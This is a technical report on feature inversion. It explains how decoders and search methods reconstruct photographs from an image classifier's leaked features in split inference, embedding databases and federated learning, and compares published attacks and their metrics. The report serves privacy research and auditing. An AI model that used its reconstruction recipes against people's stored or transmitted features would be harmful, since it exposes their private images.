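# Training a decoder to reconstruct images from a classifier's leaked features

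## Classifier features and how they leak

An image classifier is a neural network that gives a picture a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". To compute these scores, it first turns the picture into long lists of numbers called features. Features look like noise to a person, which is partly why engineers have often treated them as safer to send or store than the picture itself. Feature inversion is the attempt to reconstruct the picture from its features. One way to do this is to train a second network, a decoder, on many pairs of pictures and features until it can turn unfamiliar features into an image.

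The technique began as a way of looking inside classifiers. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained decoders to find out which properties of a picture a classifier keeps. The decoders recovered colours and rough contours even from the last layers, where there was little reason to expect them. Most later work treats inversion as an attack on privacy, but the same decoder can also be useful. Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, give the example of a camera that sends only features to a server, where someone wants to see the picture behind an alert.

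### One photograph through a classifier

ResNet-50 is a fifty-layer classifier and a frequent target of inversion experiments. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) gives its dimensions. A photograph enters as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. The first layer slides 64 small filters across the grid in steps of two pixels. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. The output, called a feature map, is a coarser grid with 64 values at each position. Four more groups of layers make the map coarser still and increase the number of values at each position.

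| Stage in ResNet-50 | Shape | Count of numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 |
| First layer | 112 × 112 × 64 | 802,816 |
| First group | 56 × 56 × 256 | 802,816 |
| Second group | 28 × 28 × 512 | 401,408 |
| Third group | 14 × 14 × 1,024 | 200,704 |
| Fourth group | 7 × 7 × 2,048 | 100,352 |
| Average over positions | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Class scores | 1,000 | 1,000 |

All the maps keep the layout of the image. The numbers in the top left corner of a map mostly describe the top left corner of the photograph, and this still holds for the 7 by 7 map, where each position corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. The network then averages each of the 2,048 channels over all 49 positions, which leaves a single feature vector with no grid. One last layer turns this vector into 1,000 class scores, and a function called softmax turns those into probabilities that add up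 to one.

The counts in the table are a poor guide to how much information about the photograph survives. An early map has five times as many numbers as the photograph but cannot contain more information about it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images*, took telescope cut-outs of 56 by 56 pixels in two colour bands, enlarged them to 224 by 224, added a constant third channel, and fed them to ResNet-50. The input contained at most 6,272 measured values, but the 7 by 7 map still had 100,352 numbers. A map with many numbers can also lose information that was in the input, because training on labels rewards a classifier for getting the label right and not for preserving details such as the print on a shirt.

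Other classifiers follow a similar path with different sizes. AlexNet, an older network that Dosovitskiy and Brox inverted, reduces a 227 by 227 pixel image to a 6 by 6 map with 256 channels, then computes two successive vectors of 4,096 numbers and finally 1,000 scores.

### Encoder, decoder and access

A classifier can be cut at any layer, and the part before the cut is the encoder, E. For an image x, it outputs the features z = E(x), which many papers call the latent representation. The set of all such outputs is the latent space. The decoder, D, takes z and produces a reconstruction x̂ = D(z). The encoder depends on where the cut is. With ResNet-50, it may end after one layer or include everything up to the pooled vector.

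An encoder is frozen if its weights stay unchanged while the decoder trains. Attackers usually work with a frozen encoder because they can't change the classifier. In an autoencoder, the encoder and decoder train together to compress and restore images, so the encoder learns to keep the information the decoder needs. A feature decoder has to work with a frozen classifier that was not trained this way.

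Someone who has leaked features but not the original photographs must build training pairs from other images, called auxiliary data. In *DRAG*, Lei, Chen and Chen (2025) split ImageNet's training set of about 1.28 million labelled photographs into two non-overlapping halves. They fine-tuned the target model on one half and trained an inversion network only on the other. Without this split, a good result might partly reflect images that both networks had been trained on.

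How much the attacker can do also depends on access to the encoder. With white-box access, the attacker has the encoder's architecture and weights, and can attack without a trained decoder by computing the features of a candidate image and adjusting its pixels step by step until the features match the leaked ones. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit images and read the resulting features.

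Black-box access is enough to train a decoder, since training uses only pairs of images and their features. Perera and colleagues run each auxiliary image through the encoder only once, before training starts. Their decoder gets no information about the encoder's architecture or about which layer the features came from. Attackers with no query access start from a much harder position. Lei and colleagues describe such attackers, who have a collection of features but must first build a substitute for the encoder.

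White-box access is not unusual, though. Lei and colleagues point out that many large systems now build on frozen vision encoders whose weights are public. Anyone who can identify the encoder can download it.

### This photograph, or a typical face

Feature inversion is easy to confuse with an older attack called model inversion. Suppose a company trains a face classifier on its employees, with one label per person. A class-level model inversion attack starts from a label and searches for an image that the classifier scores highly for it. The result is, at best, a typical face for that label, and it need not match any actual photograph.

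Feature inversion tries to reconstruct a particular photograph from its features, including the pose, the lighting and any people in the background. The photograph need not be in the classifier's training data. *What Your Features Reveal* (Ren, He et al., 2025) similarly distinguishes feature inversion, which reconstructs an input from intermediate features, from classic model inversion, which reconstructs training data from a model's final outputs.

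An attack that tries to recover the specific image behind a set of features is feature inversion, whatever the depth of the layer. For example, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained one of their decoders to recover images from AlexNet's 1,000 class scores. Terminology varies between papers. Some papers on split inference use "model inversion" for what this report calls feature inversion, and Lei and colleagues use "data reconstruction attacks".

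### Who gets to see the features

Features leak most directly through split inference, in which a device runs the first layers of a network and sends the features to a server that runs the rest. This saves computation on devices such as phones and drones. 3GPP's *6.40 AI/ML model transfer in 5GS*, part of the service requirements for 5G mobile networks, lists split inference among the AI operations a 5G system can support. The stated aim is to move the heavy computation to the network and keep the privacy-sensitive parts on the device. This protects the user only if the features sent to the server are not themselves sensitive, and feature inversion casts doubt on that.

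MPEG, the group behind many common video formats, is developing Feature Coding for Machines, a standard for compressing the features sent between an edge device and a cloud server. SIGMM Records' *MPEG Column* reports that it reached Draft International Standard at the group's 156th meeting. The column also describes a possible use, in which drones inspecting wind turbine blades would run the first layers on board and leave the rest to a ground station. Most machine-to-machine systems still stream ordinary video, according to *Emerging Standards for Machine-to-Machine Video Coding* (Nadar, 2026), so split inference is better seen as something the industry is preparing for than as the current norm.

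In split inference, the server sees the features of every image the device processes. Lei and colleagues make the usual assumption that the server is "honest-but-curious", meaning that it runs its share of the network correctly but also tries to reconstruct the inputs. Ren and colleagues add an outsider who intercepts the transmission. Encrypting the link would stop the outsider but not the server, which has to read the features to complete the inference.

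Features can also leak from databases. A face recognition system typically stores a template for each enrolled person, a feature vector that it compares with the vector from a new camera image. Image search similarly stores a vector, or embedding, for every picture in the collection. The operator can see these vectors, and so can anyone who copies the database. Stored features last longer than transmitted ones, which matters for defence because a decoder trained years from now will work on a copy made today.

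Results from split inference do not automatically carry over to such databases. A template or embedding is usually one vector without a grid, whereas Perera and colleagues assume that features share the layout of the image. However, attackers may have easier access to the encoder. Lei and colleagues, working in a split-inference setting, attacked CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels. Both encoders are public and widely used, and anyone who copies a database of embeddings from a public encoder has white-box access to that encoder from the start.

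Features can also leak through training, the last of the routes. In federated learning, as 3GPP describes it, each device downloads a shared model, trains it on its own data and reports the interim results. A server combines the reports into a new model and sends it out again. The server receives only changes to the model, not photographs or features, but it can sometimes work out the features from those changes. It also has the encoder, because it distributed the model. Federated learning puts the devices' training images at risk, whereas split inference exposes the images they classify.

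### Measuring a reconstruction

With the original photograph at hand, the simplest check is to compare pixels. Scale every pixel value to lie between 0 and 1, subtract the reconstruction from the original, square the differences and average them over all pixels and colours. This is the mean squared error, MSE. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR, puts it on a logarithmic scale in decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

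An MSE of 0.01 gives 10 · log₁₀(100) = 20 dB, and an MSE of 0.001 gives 10 · log₁₀(1,000) = 30 dB. Each increase of 10 dB means the squared error is ten times smaller. On a scale of 0 to 255, 20 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 25 levels per value, and 30 dB to about 8. The realistic floor is above 0 dB, since a plain grey rectangle already scores 12 dB against a picture whose values all lie 0.25 away from that grey.

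Real results fall in this range. Ren and colleagues inverted ResNet-50 and reached 30.0 dB from the output of the first group of layers and 20.3 dB from the last, so the squared error is roughly nine times as large at the deeper layer.

PSNR treats each pixel on its own, and people do not look at pictures that way. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares small windows of the two images by their average brightness μ, their variance σ² and the covariance σ₁₂ between them:

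SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + c₁)(2σ₁₂ + c₂)] / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + c₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + c₂)]

The small constants c₁ and c₂ keep the ratio stable in dark or flat areas. Identical windows score 1, and the image's score is the average over all windows. A uniform shift in brightness lowers SSIM only slightly as long as the pattern stays intact, while blur lowers it more because blur reduces the variance.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), the standard measure of how well a decoder inverts features, is itself a distance between features. It passes two images through a pretrained classifier, takes the features at several layers, normalises them, and adds up the weighted squared differences. The weights are fitted to human judgements about which of two distorted patches looks closer to an original. Identical images score 0, and lower is better.

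The Fréchet inception distance, FID, works on two whole sets of images, here the originals and the reconstructions. It runs every image through a particular classifier, Inception, collects the feature vectors, and summarises each set by its mean μ and covariance matrix Σ:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A low FID means that the reconstructions, as a group, have similar statistics to the originals. Papers often write rFID when the images are reconstructions. FID doesn't measure whether each reconstruction matches its own original, so it would stay the same if every reconstruction were paired with the wrong one. A decoder can therefore do well on FID and badly on PSNR, or the reverse. FID also needs many images for a stable estimate of the covariance. Lei and colleagues, who tested on ten images from each of three datasets,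 relied on LPIPS, multi-scale SSIM, and a similarity score from a separate vision network.

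## Training a decoder on pairs of images and features

Dosovitskiy and Brox treated feature inversion as an ordinary prediction problem, in which the features are the input and the image is the correct answer. Most trained decoders still follow their recipe:

1. Collect a set of auxiliary images, x₁ to x_N.
2. Run each image through the frozen encoder E and store the pair (xᵢ, zᵢ), where zᵢ = E(xᵢ).
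3. Start with a decoder D whose weights w are random. Feed it a small batch of stored features and compare its outputs with the images they came from.
4. Change the weights slightly to reduce the squared pixel error, and move on to the next batch. Repeat for many passes over the data.
5. Freeze the decoder and apply it to features whose images are unknown.

Steps 3 and 4 look for the weights that minimise

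Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − D(zᵢ; w)‖²

where ‖·‖² adds up the squared differences over all pixels and colours. Every image serves as its own correct answer, so nobody has to label anything.

Only step 2 uses the encoder, and no step requires the encoder's gradients, which describe how the features would change if a pixel changed. Dosovitskiy and Brox could therefore invert even local binary patterns, a hand-designed description of texture that has no usable gradients.

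### A decoder for 1,000 class scores

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet. The hardest case was the last layer, FC8, which outputs one score for each of 1,000 classes and has no spatial grid. Its decoder had to turn these scores into a 128 by 128 pixel image, which has 49,152 values.

| Step in the FC8 decoder | Output |
|---|---|
| Class scores from AlexNet | 1,000 |
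| Three fully connected layers | 4,096 each |
| Reshape into a grid | 4 × 4 × 256 |
| Upsampling layer 1 | 8 × 8 × 256 |
| Upsampling layer 2 | 16 × 16 × 128 |
| Upsampling layer 3 | 32 × 32 × 64 |
| Upsampling layer 4 | 64 × 64 × 32 |
| Upsampling layer 5 | 128 × 128 × 3 |

In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input. The last of these layers produces 4,096 numbers, which the reshape arranges as a 4 by 4 grid with 256 values at each position. Each upsampling layer then doubles the grid's width and height by replacing every value with a 2 by 2 block that has the original value in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The layer then slides 5 by 5 filters over the result to fill the gaps.

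The three fully connected layers, which work out a coarse layout from a list of scores that has none, hold about 38 million of the decoder's roughly 40 million weights. The decoder for CONV5, the last AlexNet layer whose features form a grid, doesn't need these layers. It applies three ordinary convolutional layers and five upsampling layers to the 6 by 6 map and outputs an image of 192 by 192 pixels.

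Dosovitskiy and Brox trained their decoders on the ImageNet training set in batches of 64 images, with 15 passes over the data for the shallower decoders and up to 60 for the deeper ones. They tested on ImageNet validation images, which neither AlexNet nor the decoders had trained on. However, the decoders trained on the same images as AlexNet, and an outside attacker may not have those images.

Later versions change the architecture or the error measure more than the procedure. *DiffusedSplitFed* (2026) tests its proposed defence for medical images with decoders trained on stored pairs to minimise mean squared error. *Quantized-Tinyllava* (2025) uses a convolutional decoder to turn a 27 by 27 map with 1,280 channels into a 384 by 384 image. It has only 5,000 pairs, a fifth of them set aside for validation. Because squared error on its own has a well-known side effect, it adds absolute error,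 LPIPS and a comparison of features from another classifier.

### Why squared error produces blur

Suppose that two pictures of a striped shirt produce exactly the same features, because the encoder has discarded the position of the stripes. Along one row of pixels, with 1 for white and 0 for black, the pictures are:

- A: 1, 0, 1, 0
- B: 0, 1, 0, 1

Pictures A and B are equally common in the auxiliary data and give the decoder the same input, so it has to produce the same output for both. If it outputs A, its mean squared error is 0 when the picture was A and 1 when it was B, for an average of 0.5. If it outputs grey, with a value of 0.5 everywhere, the error is 0.25 in both cases. Grey therefore gives the lower average error, although no shirt in the data is grey.

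If A is three times as common as B, the best output is 0.75, 0.25, 0.75, 0.25. The stripes return in the same positions as in A, at half their contrast. The average error is 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for always outputting A.

The same holds for any number of images. Let m be the average of all images that could have produced the features z, weighted by how common they are. For any output y that the decoder might give,

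E[‖x − y‖² | z] = E[‖x − m‖² | z] + ‖m − y‖²

The left side is the expected squared error. The first term on the right is the spread of the possible images around their average, and the decoder can't change it. The second term is zero only when y = m, so the best possible output is m = E[x | z], the conditional mean, which Dosovitskiy and Brox call the expected pre-image.

The average of many photographs usually looks blurred rather than grey. If the features locate the edge of a roof only to within ten pixels, the average shows that edge as a gradual ramp ten pixels wide. Details that all the possible images share remain sharp. Dosovitskiy and Brox used the blur to study the classifier, since the amount of blur indicates how much variation the features ignore.

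A real decoder only approximates the conditional mean. Two auxiliary photographs almost never have identical features, so the decoder has to learn from images whose features are similar. A small or badly trained decoder may also blur details that the features do determine. Blur alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the encoder discarded a detail or the decoder failed to recover it.

The best output depends on the error measure. Minimizing absolute error gives each pixel's median value instead of its mean. In the example where A is three times as common, a decoder trained on absolute error would output A at full contrast and would be completely wrong a quarter of the time.

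Perera and colleagues measured the trade-off directly. Their decoder is of a type that generates missing detail, and it can build an image in one step or many. A single step should return approximately the conditional mean, computed in a compressed image space. On features from the classifier ConvNeXt, one step gave 21.87 dB and an LPIPS of 0.421. The usual setting, which runs the network twenty times per image, gave 20.78 dB and an LPIPS of 0.171. The one-step images were closer to the originals pixel by pixel, but much less similar by LPIPS, the perceptual measure.

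### What the first decoders recovered

Dosovitskiy and Brox first tested their method on hand-designed descriptors, including HOG (histogram of oriented gradients), which divides a greyscale image into small cells and records the directions of the brightness changes in each. They measured error as the pixel distance between the original and the reconstruction, divided by the average distance between two test images. On HOG, their decoder's error was 0.24, compared with 0.61 for HOGgles, an earlier method for this descriptor, and 0.63 for a search method by Mahendran and Vedaldi.

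Dosovitskiy and Brox acknowledge that some of this lead was to be expected, because only their method was trained to minimise pixel error. But the decoder also restored properties that HOG should not contain. It made dark regions dark, although the descriptor normalises brightness away, and multiplying the input's brightness by 10 or 0.1 hardly changed the result. It also added colour, which was often correct for sky, sea, grass and trees. Some areas stayed grey when the content didn't indicate a colour, as with people's clothing, and occasionally the colour was wrong. Since the descriptors came from greyscale images, the colours must have come from the decoder's image prior, which is what it had learned about how photographs usually look.

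In AlexNet, reconstructions from the convolutional layers closely resembled the originals but gradually lost fine detail with depth. Quality dropped most between CONV5 and FC6, the first layer without a spatial grid, where the error roughly doubled. The error is a distance, not a squared distance, so doubling it lowers PSNR by about 6 dB. Even the blurred images from FC7 and FC8 kept the colours and the approximate positions of large objects.

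To study colour, Dosovitskiy and Brox took a photograph of a red apple, made green and blue versions, and ran all three through AlexNet. The decoder recovered the right colour from the FC8 scores each time. They then set all but the five largest scores to zero, and in another test removed only those five. The reconstruction depended little on the top five, and most of the information lay in the small probabilities of the other 995 classes, which users of a classifier normally ignore.

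This suggests that a service reveals much more by returning all 1,000 probabilities than by returning only the top five. How much more is unclear, because the decoder was trained only on complete lists of scores. A decoder trained on top-five lists might reconstruct images from them more accurately.

The exact feature values often mattered little as well. When the researchers replaced every nonzero value in FC6 and FC7 with the same positive constant, the reconstructions hardly changed. Setting a random half of the values to zero damaged them more. Almost all the recoverable information in FC6 was in which features were active, so rounding the values more coarsely would do little to hide the image.

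Dosovitskiy and Brox also fed the decoders feature vectors whose values they had drawn at random. The decoders for the fully connected layers produced somewhat realistic images from these vectors, even though the vectors did not come from photographs. A plausible reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that the details it shows were in the features. When they trained the decoder jointly with the encoder, as an autoencoder, random vectors produced much less natural images. A decoder trained on a frozen classifier's features therefore appears to have to rely more on the prior.

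### Searching for an image that matches

The main alternative to a trained decoder is to search for the image directly. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to reduce

‖E(x) − z‖² / ‖z‖² + λR(x)

The first term measures how far the candidate's features are from the target features. The second term, the regulariser R, penalises images that look unnatural, and λ sets its weight. Mahendran and Vedaldi penalised extreme pixel values and total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. Plain total variation left isolated spikes in the image. Squaring the differences removed the spikes but softened the edges.

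This search needs the encoder's gradients and must start over for each image. Dosovitskiy and Brox report that it takes about 6 seconds per image on a GPU, while one pass through a trained decoder takes roughly 5 milliseconds, so the decoder is about 1,200 times faster.

The search also minimises the distance between features rather than between pixels, and Mahendran and Vedaldi scored their results the same way. By that measure, their error on HOG was 28%, against 66% for HOGgles. This much closer match in features brought no improvement in Dosovitskiy and Brox's pixel comparison, where Mahendran and Vedaldi's error was 0.63 and HOGgles' was 0.61.

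The gap was even clearer in AlexNet. FC8 was one of the easiest layers to match, with an average feature error of 8.5%, but the reconstructed images were far from the originals. Reconstructions of a flamingo contained several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes. With a weaker regulariser, the feature error fell to 5.3%, but the results barely resembled natural images.

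This search produced sharper pictures from the higher layers than the trained decoders did, but with the wrong colours and positions. The striped shirt example helps to explain why. A search returns either A or B, which both fit the features, at full contrast. It returns the wrong one half the time, so its average squared error is 0.5, twice that of grey.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the decoders showed that the deep features contain information about colour and position. Two other differences probably contribute. The search stops at an approximate match, and the remaining mismatch of several percent may be larger than the small differences that encode colour. The search also covers images that no camera would produce, while the decoder was trained only on photographs.

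Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, found the same ambiguity with a recent search method. Three runs from different random starts matched the target features about equally well, but the images they produced resembled the source image only weakly. Shu's proposed replacement traces features back through the network using the original input, so it can help interpret a model, but someone who has only the features cannot use it.

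Researchers still often use simple pixel search to examine encoders. *Hypersolid* (2026) uses it to illustrate a new encoder. The search starts with a canvas of 28 by 28 pixels and enlarges it to 224 by 224, running 4,000 steps at each of five sizes. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) applies pixel search to features predicted from recordings of brain activity, and repeats it with progressively stronger image priors.

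### Search with a learned prior

The strongest recent searches replace total variation with a model that has learned what photographs look like. *Unlocking Visual Secrets* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into images by removing the noise step by step. The attack adjusts the model's random input until the resulting image's features match the leaked ones. An attacker who knows something about the picture can also constrain the model with a description in words.

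DRAG, the attack by Lei and colleagues, steers the diffusion process while it runs. At each of 250 steps, it estimates the finished image from the current noisy one, passes the estimate through the encoder, and compares the resulting features with the leaked ones. It then uses the gradient of the difference to steer the next step towards a better match. DRAG repeats each step 16 times, adding a little noise back between repeats, for 4,000 rounds in all.

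At the last layer of a transformer version of CLIP, DRAG reached an LPIPS of 0.186 (lower is better), while three earlier search methods scored between 0.579 and 0.602. At shallow layers, a search method with a much simpler prior did better than DRAG, since the features there leave little for the prior to fill in.

Lei and colleagues also trained a decoder by the standard method, using 100,000 batches of 256 images, or about 40 passes over their half of ImageNet. Their hybrid method, DRAG++, adds noise to the decoder's output and refines the result with DRAG. In the table, higher MS-SSIM (multi-scale SSIM) and lower LPIPS are better.

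| CLIP layer | MS-SSIM: decoder | DRAG | DRAG++ | LPIPS: decoder | DRAG | DRAG++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.991 | 0.959 | 0.961 | 0.011 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| 3 | 0.976 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.035 |
| 6 | 0.912 | 0.903 | 0.909 | 0.180 | 0.047 | 0.046 |
| 9 | 0.819 | 0.797 | 0.822 | 0.299 | 0.097 | 0.088 |
| 12 | 0.744 | 0.674 | 0.726 | 0.362 | 0.186 | 0.169 |

At layer 0 the plain decoder was best on both measures. At layer 12 it still had the highest structural similarity, but its reconstructions were about twice as far from the originals by LPIPS as those from either version of DRAG. This is roughly how a conditional mean should look, since averaging keeps large structures but removes texture. With only thirty test images, the small differences in the table mean little, but the LPIPS gap from layer 6 on is large.

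DRAG depends heavily on its prior. When Lei and colleagues swapped in a diffusion model trained only on bedrooms, the LPIPS at layer 12 rose from 0.186 to 0.494, which was still better than the scores of the three earlier searches.

In *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reconstruct images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator turns random vectors into realistic images in one pass. They first search for a vector whose image has features close to the leaked ones. Then they adjust the values passed between the generator's blocks, from the early blocks, which control the overall face, to the late ones, which control fine detail. They limit how far these values can move to keep the face realistic.

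The target was ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, trained on face images of 64 by 64 pixels. Qiu and colleagues cut it at three depths, and tested their search with and without access to the encoder's gradients. These are their results, together with those of a trained decoder and a search that uses total variation:

| Method | Shallow cut: PSNR / LPIPS | Middle cut: PSNR / LPIPS | Deep cut: PSNR / LPIPS |
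|---|---|---|---|
| GAN search, white-box | 33.1 / 0.048 | 27.4 / 0.118 | 21.8 / 0.223 |
| Trained decoder | 25.1 / 0.241 | 23.0 / 0.279 | 20.8 / 0.292 |
| Total variation search, white-box | 24.1 / 0.266 | 21.3 / 0.413 | 14.1 / 0.642 |
| GAN search, black-box | 19.3 / 0.261 | 17.5 / 0.287 | 14.3 / 0.357 |

With white-box access, the GAN search was clearly the best method, even on PSNR, where a trained decoder should have an advantage. It led by 8 dB at the shallow cut. A decoder that returned the conditional mean would have the lowest possible average squared error, so this one was probably far from optimal. The lead shrank to 1 dB at the deep cut, and it depended on a generator trained on other people's faces from the same dataset. With a generator trained on a different face dataset, the search fell to 18.9 dB at the deep cut, below the decoder's 20.8 dB. Qiu and colleagues did not test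 the decoder with mismatched data, which might have lowered its score too.

Running time is the main drawback. Qiu and colleagues use 20,000 iterations and name the amount of computation as a key limitation. A DRAG run takes about 33 minutes, so at one image per run, a thousand leaked images would take about 23 days on one graphics processor. A trained decoder as fast as Dosovitskiy and Brox's would take about five seconds for the same thousand, after being trained once.

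Without the encoder's weights, the order is reversed, and the trained decoder did better than the black-box version of the GAN search at every cut on both measures. The black-box search has to estimate a useful direction by trying many candidates.

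## Information the encoder lost and errors the decoder makes

Blur alone doesn't show whether the encoder discarded a detail or the decoder failed to recover it. Anyone who has to protect features needs to know which, because a better decoder may recover what the first one missed, but no decoder can recover what the encoder discarded. In theory, squared error splits exactly into a part from each cause, but measuring each part is much harder.

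### The floor and the shortfall

Let m = E[x | z] again be the conditional mean, and let g be any decoder. The error is then

x − g(z) = (x − m) + (m − g(z))

Squaring this gives two squares and a cross term, 2(x − m) · (m − g(z)). For fixed features, m − g(z) is a fixed vector, while x − m averages to zero because m is the average of x. The cross term therefore vanishes, which leaves

E‖x − g(z)‖² = E‖x − E[x | z]‖² + E‖E[x | z] − g(z)‖²

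The expected distance between the image and the conditional mean is the lowest expected error any decoder can achieve, and it depends on the encoder and the images. The distance between the conditional mean and the decoder's output is error the decoder adds, which a larger network or better training can reduce.

Suppose that, given the features, a pixel is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. A decoder that predicts the conditional mean, 0.5, is always off by 0.3, so the lowest achievable expected squared error is 0.3² = 0.09. A decoder that picks one of the two values at random is right half the time and off by 0.6 the other half, for an average squared error of 0.18.

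| Decoder's output | Floor | Shortfall | Total error | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 10.5 dB |
| Always 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10.0 dB |
| 0.2 or 0.8 at random | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 7.4 dB |
| Always 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 7.4 dB |

The floor also depends on what the attacker knows apart from the features. Suppose the attacker learns from a caption that the photograph shows a night scene, which raises the probability of the dark value to 0.9. The conditional mean moves to 0.26 and the floor drops to about 0.032. Averaged over all pictures, such extra knowledge can lower the floor but cannot raise it.

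### The price of a realistic image

The decoder that picks at random has twice the squared error of the one that always outputs 0.5, a loss of 3 dB. But the random decoder's outputs look right, because real pixels in this example are never 0.5.

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, showed that this conflict is general. They define distortion as the average difference between a reconstruction and its original. Perceptual quality, in their sense, ignores the original and depends only on how closely the outputs as a group follow the statistics of real images. They relate it to a guessing game in which an ideal observer sees one image and has to decide whether it is real or reconstructed. The observer is right with probability

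½ + ½ · d_TV

where d_TV is the total variation distance between the two groups. It is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they have no images in common.

In the pixel example, the decoder that always outputs 0.5 has the lowest possible squared error, but the observer can always tell its output from a real pixel. With the random picker, the observer can only guess and is right half the time. The decoder that always outputs 0.8 has the same squared error as the random picker, but the observer is right 75% of the time, because a value of 0.2 must be real.

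Blau and Michaeli proved that the trade-off exists for every measure of distortion. LPIPS is such a measure because it compares each output with its original, so switching to it from squared error changes the trade-off but doesn't remove it. When distortion is a distance between deep features, several different outputs can tie for the lowest distortion. In that case, at least one of the tied decoders still produces images with the wrong statistics.

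Choosing the single most probable image doesn't solve the problem either. Blau and Michaeli tested this by adding noise to 54,000 images of handwritten digits and 5,400 blank images. As the noise increased, the most probable image was more often the blank one, even though ten out of eleven images were digits, because each digit was different and all the blanks were the same.

For squared error, the size of the trade-off has an exact formula. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives it in the form

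D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})²

a result that goes back to *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021). D* is the floor, and P* is the distance between the conditional means, as a group, and real images. P is the distance from real images that one is willing to accept, and D(P) is the lowest error possible at that distance. The distance is the Wasserstein-2 distance, the smallest root-mean-square change that would turn one group into the other.

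Changing a set of 0.5s into an equal mix of 0.2s and 0.8s moves every value by 0.3, so P* = 0.3 for the pixel. Perfect realism then adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the minimum error, which gives the random picker's error of 0.18. The first steps away from the blurred average add little error. A decoder that outputs 0.35 or 0.65 at random gets halfway to perfect realism but adds only 0.0225, a quarter of what perfect realism adds.

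Perfect realism requires at most a doubling of the error. Replacing each conditional mean with its own original produces real images, and the mean squared change is exactly D*. The smallest mean squared change that achieves this, P*², is therefore at most D*, and it can be much smaller. If a value follows a bell curve and the decoder receives it with added noise of equal variance, the conditional mean also follows a bell curve but has too little spread. Multiplying it by √2 restores the spread and raises the error from 0.5 to 0.586, a loss of only 0.7 dB.

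This matters when comparing a blurry decoder with a sharp one. The generative decoder of Perera and colleagues lost 1.1 dB when it ran for twenty steps instead of one, but its LPIPS improved greatly. A loss of that size is not evidence that the sharper version extracts less information from the features, though a gap well above 3 dB needs another explanation.

### An upper bound from every decoder

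Since the shortfall is never negative, any decoder's squared error is at least as large as the floor, so testing a decoder gives an upper bound on the floor. If the error is high, the encoder may have discarded the information, or the decoder may be weak.

Ren and colleagues compared several attacks on the same encoder and layer, using the output of ResNet-50's last group of layers. Mahendran and Vedaldi's pixel search and deep image prior, which fits a fresh, untrained network to each set of features, both reached 13.6 dB. A variant of deep image prior reached 11.6 dB. Ren and colleagues' own decoder reached 20.3 dB, and a version without its refinement stage reached 20.4 dB.

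An auditor with only the older methods would have estimated the squared error at about 0.044. The better decoder lowered it to about 0.009, so nearly four fifths of deep image prior's error was avoidable. The preference for sharp images can't explain this gap, because a decoder that drew a random image from the correct set of possibilities would have scored at most 3 dB below the best decoder, and still above 17 dB.

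The 20.4 dB is only the best result of one comparison. It shows that the floor is a squared error of at most 0.009 for photographs like those in ImageNet, but testing this decoder further cannot show how much lower the floor is.

The test images also have to be new to the decoder. Two different photographs will almost never produce exactly the same 100,352 numbers in ResNet-50's last map, so a decoder that had memorised its training images could use those numbers to look up the right one and score perfectly. That score would not measure how well it reconstructs other photographs.

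### Information a decoder can use

The same thought experiment raises a problem with the floor. If a decoder had unlimited computing power and a list of every photograph anyone might take, it could run them all through the encoder and return the one whose features match. If few photographs share exactly the same features, the true floor may be near zero even for a deep layer, although no real decoder comes close to it.

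Cryptography has the same gap between what a message contains and what a reader can extract. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an intercepted message encrypted with RSA. In Shannon's information theory, the encrypted text contains all the information in the plain text, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a reader with limited computation and no key can extract practically none of it.

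Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a predictive family V, the set of models that the reader is able to use. Their definition, for a reader who has the features z and wants the image x, is

I_V(z → x) = H_V(x) − H_V(x | z)

H_V(x | z) is the lowest average surprise, measured as the negative log-probability, that any model in V can achieve with the features. H_V(x) is the lowest it can achieve without them. Suppose each model predicts an image surrounded by bell-shaped uncertainty of a fixed width, with variance ½ per value. The logarithm then turns into a squared distance, and the definition becomes

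usable information = total variance of x − lowest squared error of any decoder in V

Xu and colleagues state this for linear decoders, but the same algebra holds for any family of decoders that includes the constant functions. If V contains every possible function, the lowest squared error it can achieve equals the floor.

A small example shows how much the decoder family matters. Suppose two features are each on or off, with all four combinations equally common. A pixel is 0.8 if exactly one feature is on, and 0.2 otherwise. The features determine the pixel, so the error floor is zero. But a linear decoder, which can only compute a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, does best by always predicting 0.5. Its error is 0.09, the full variance of the pixel, so its usable information is zero. A network with one hidden layer can compute the pixel exactly. *Bridging Functional and Representational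 Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a representation can hold a lot of information in a strongly nonlinear form that a given model can barely use.

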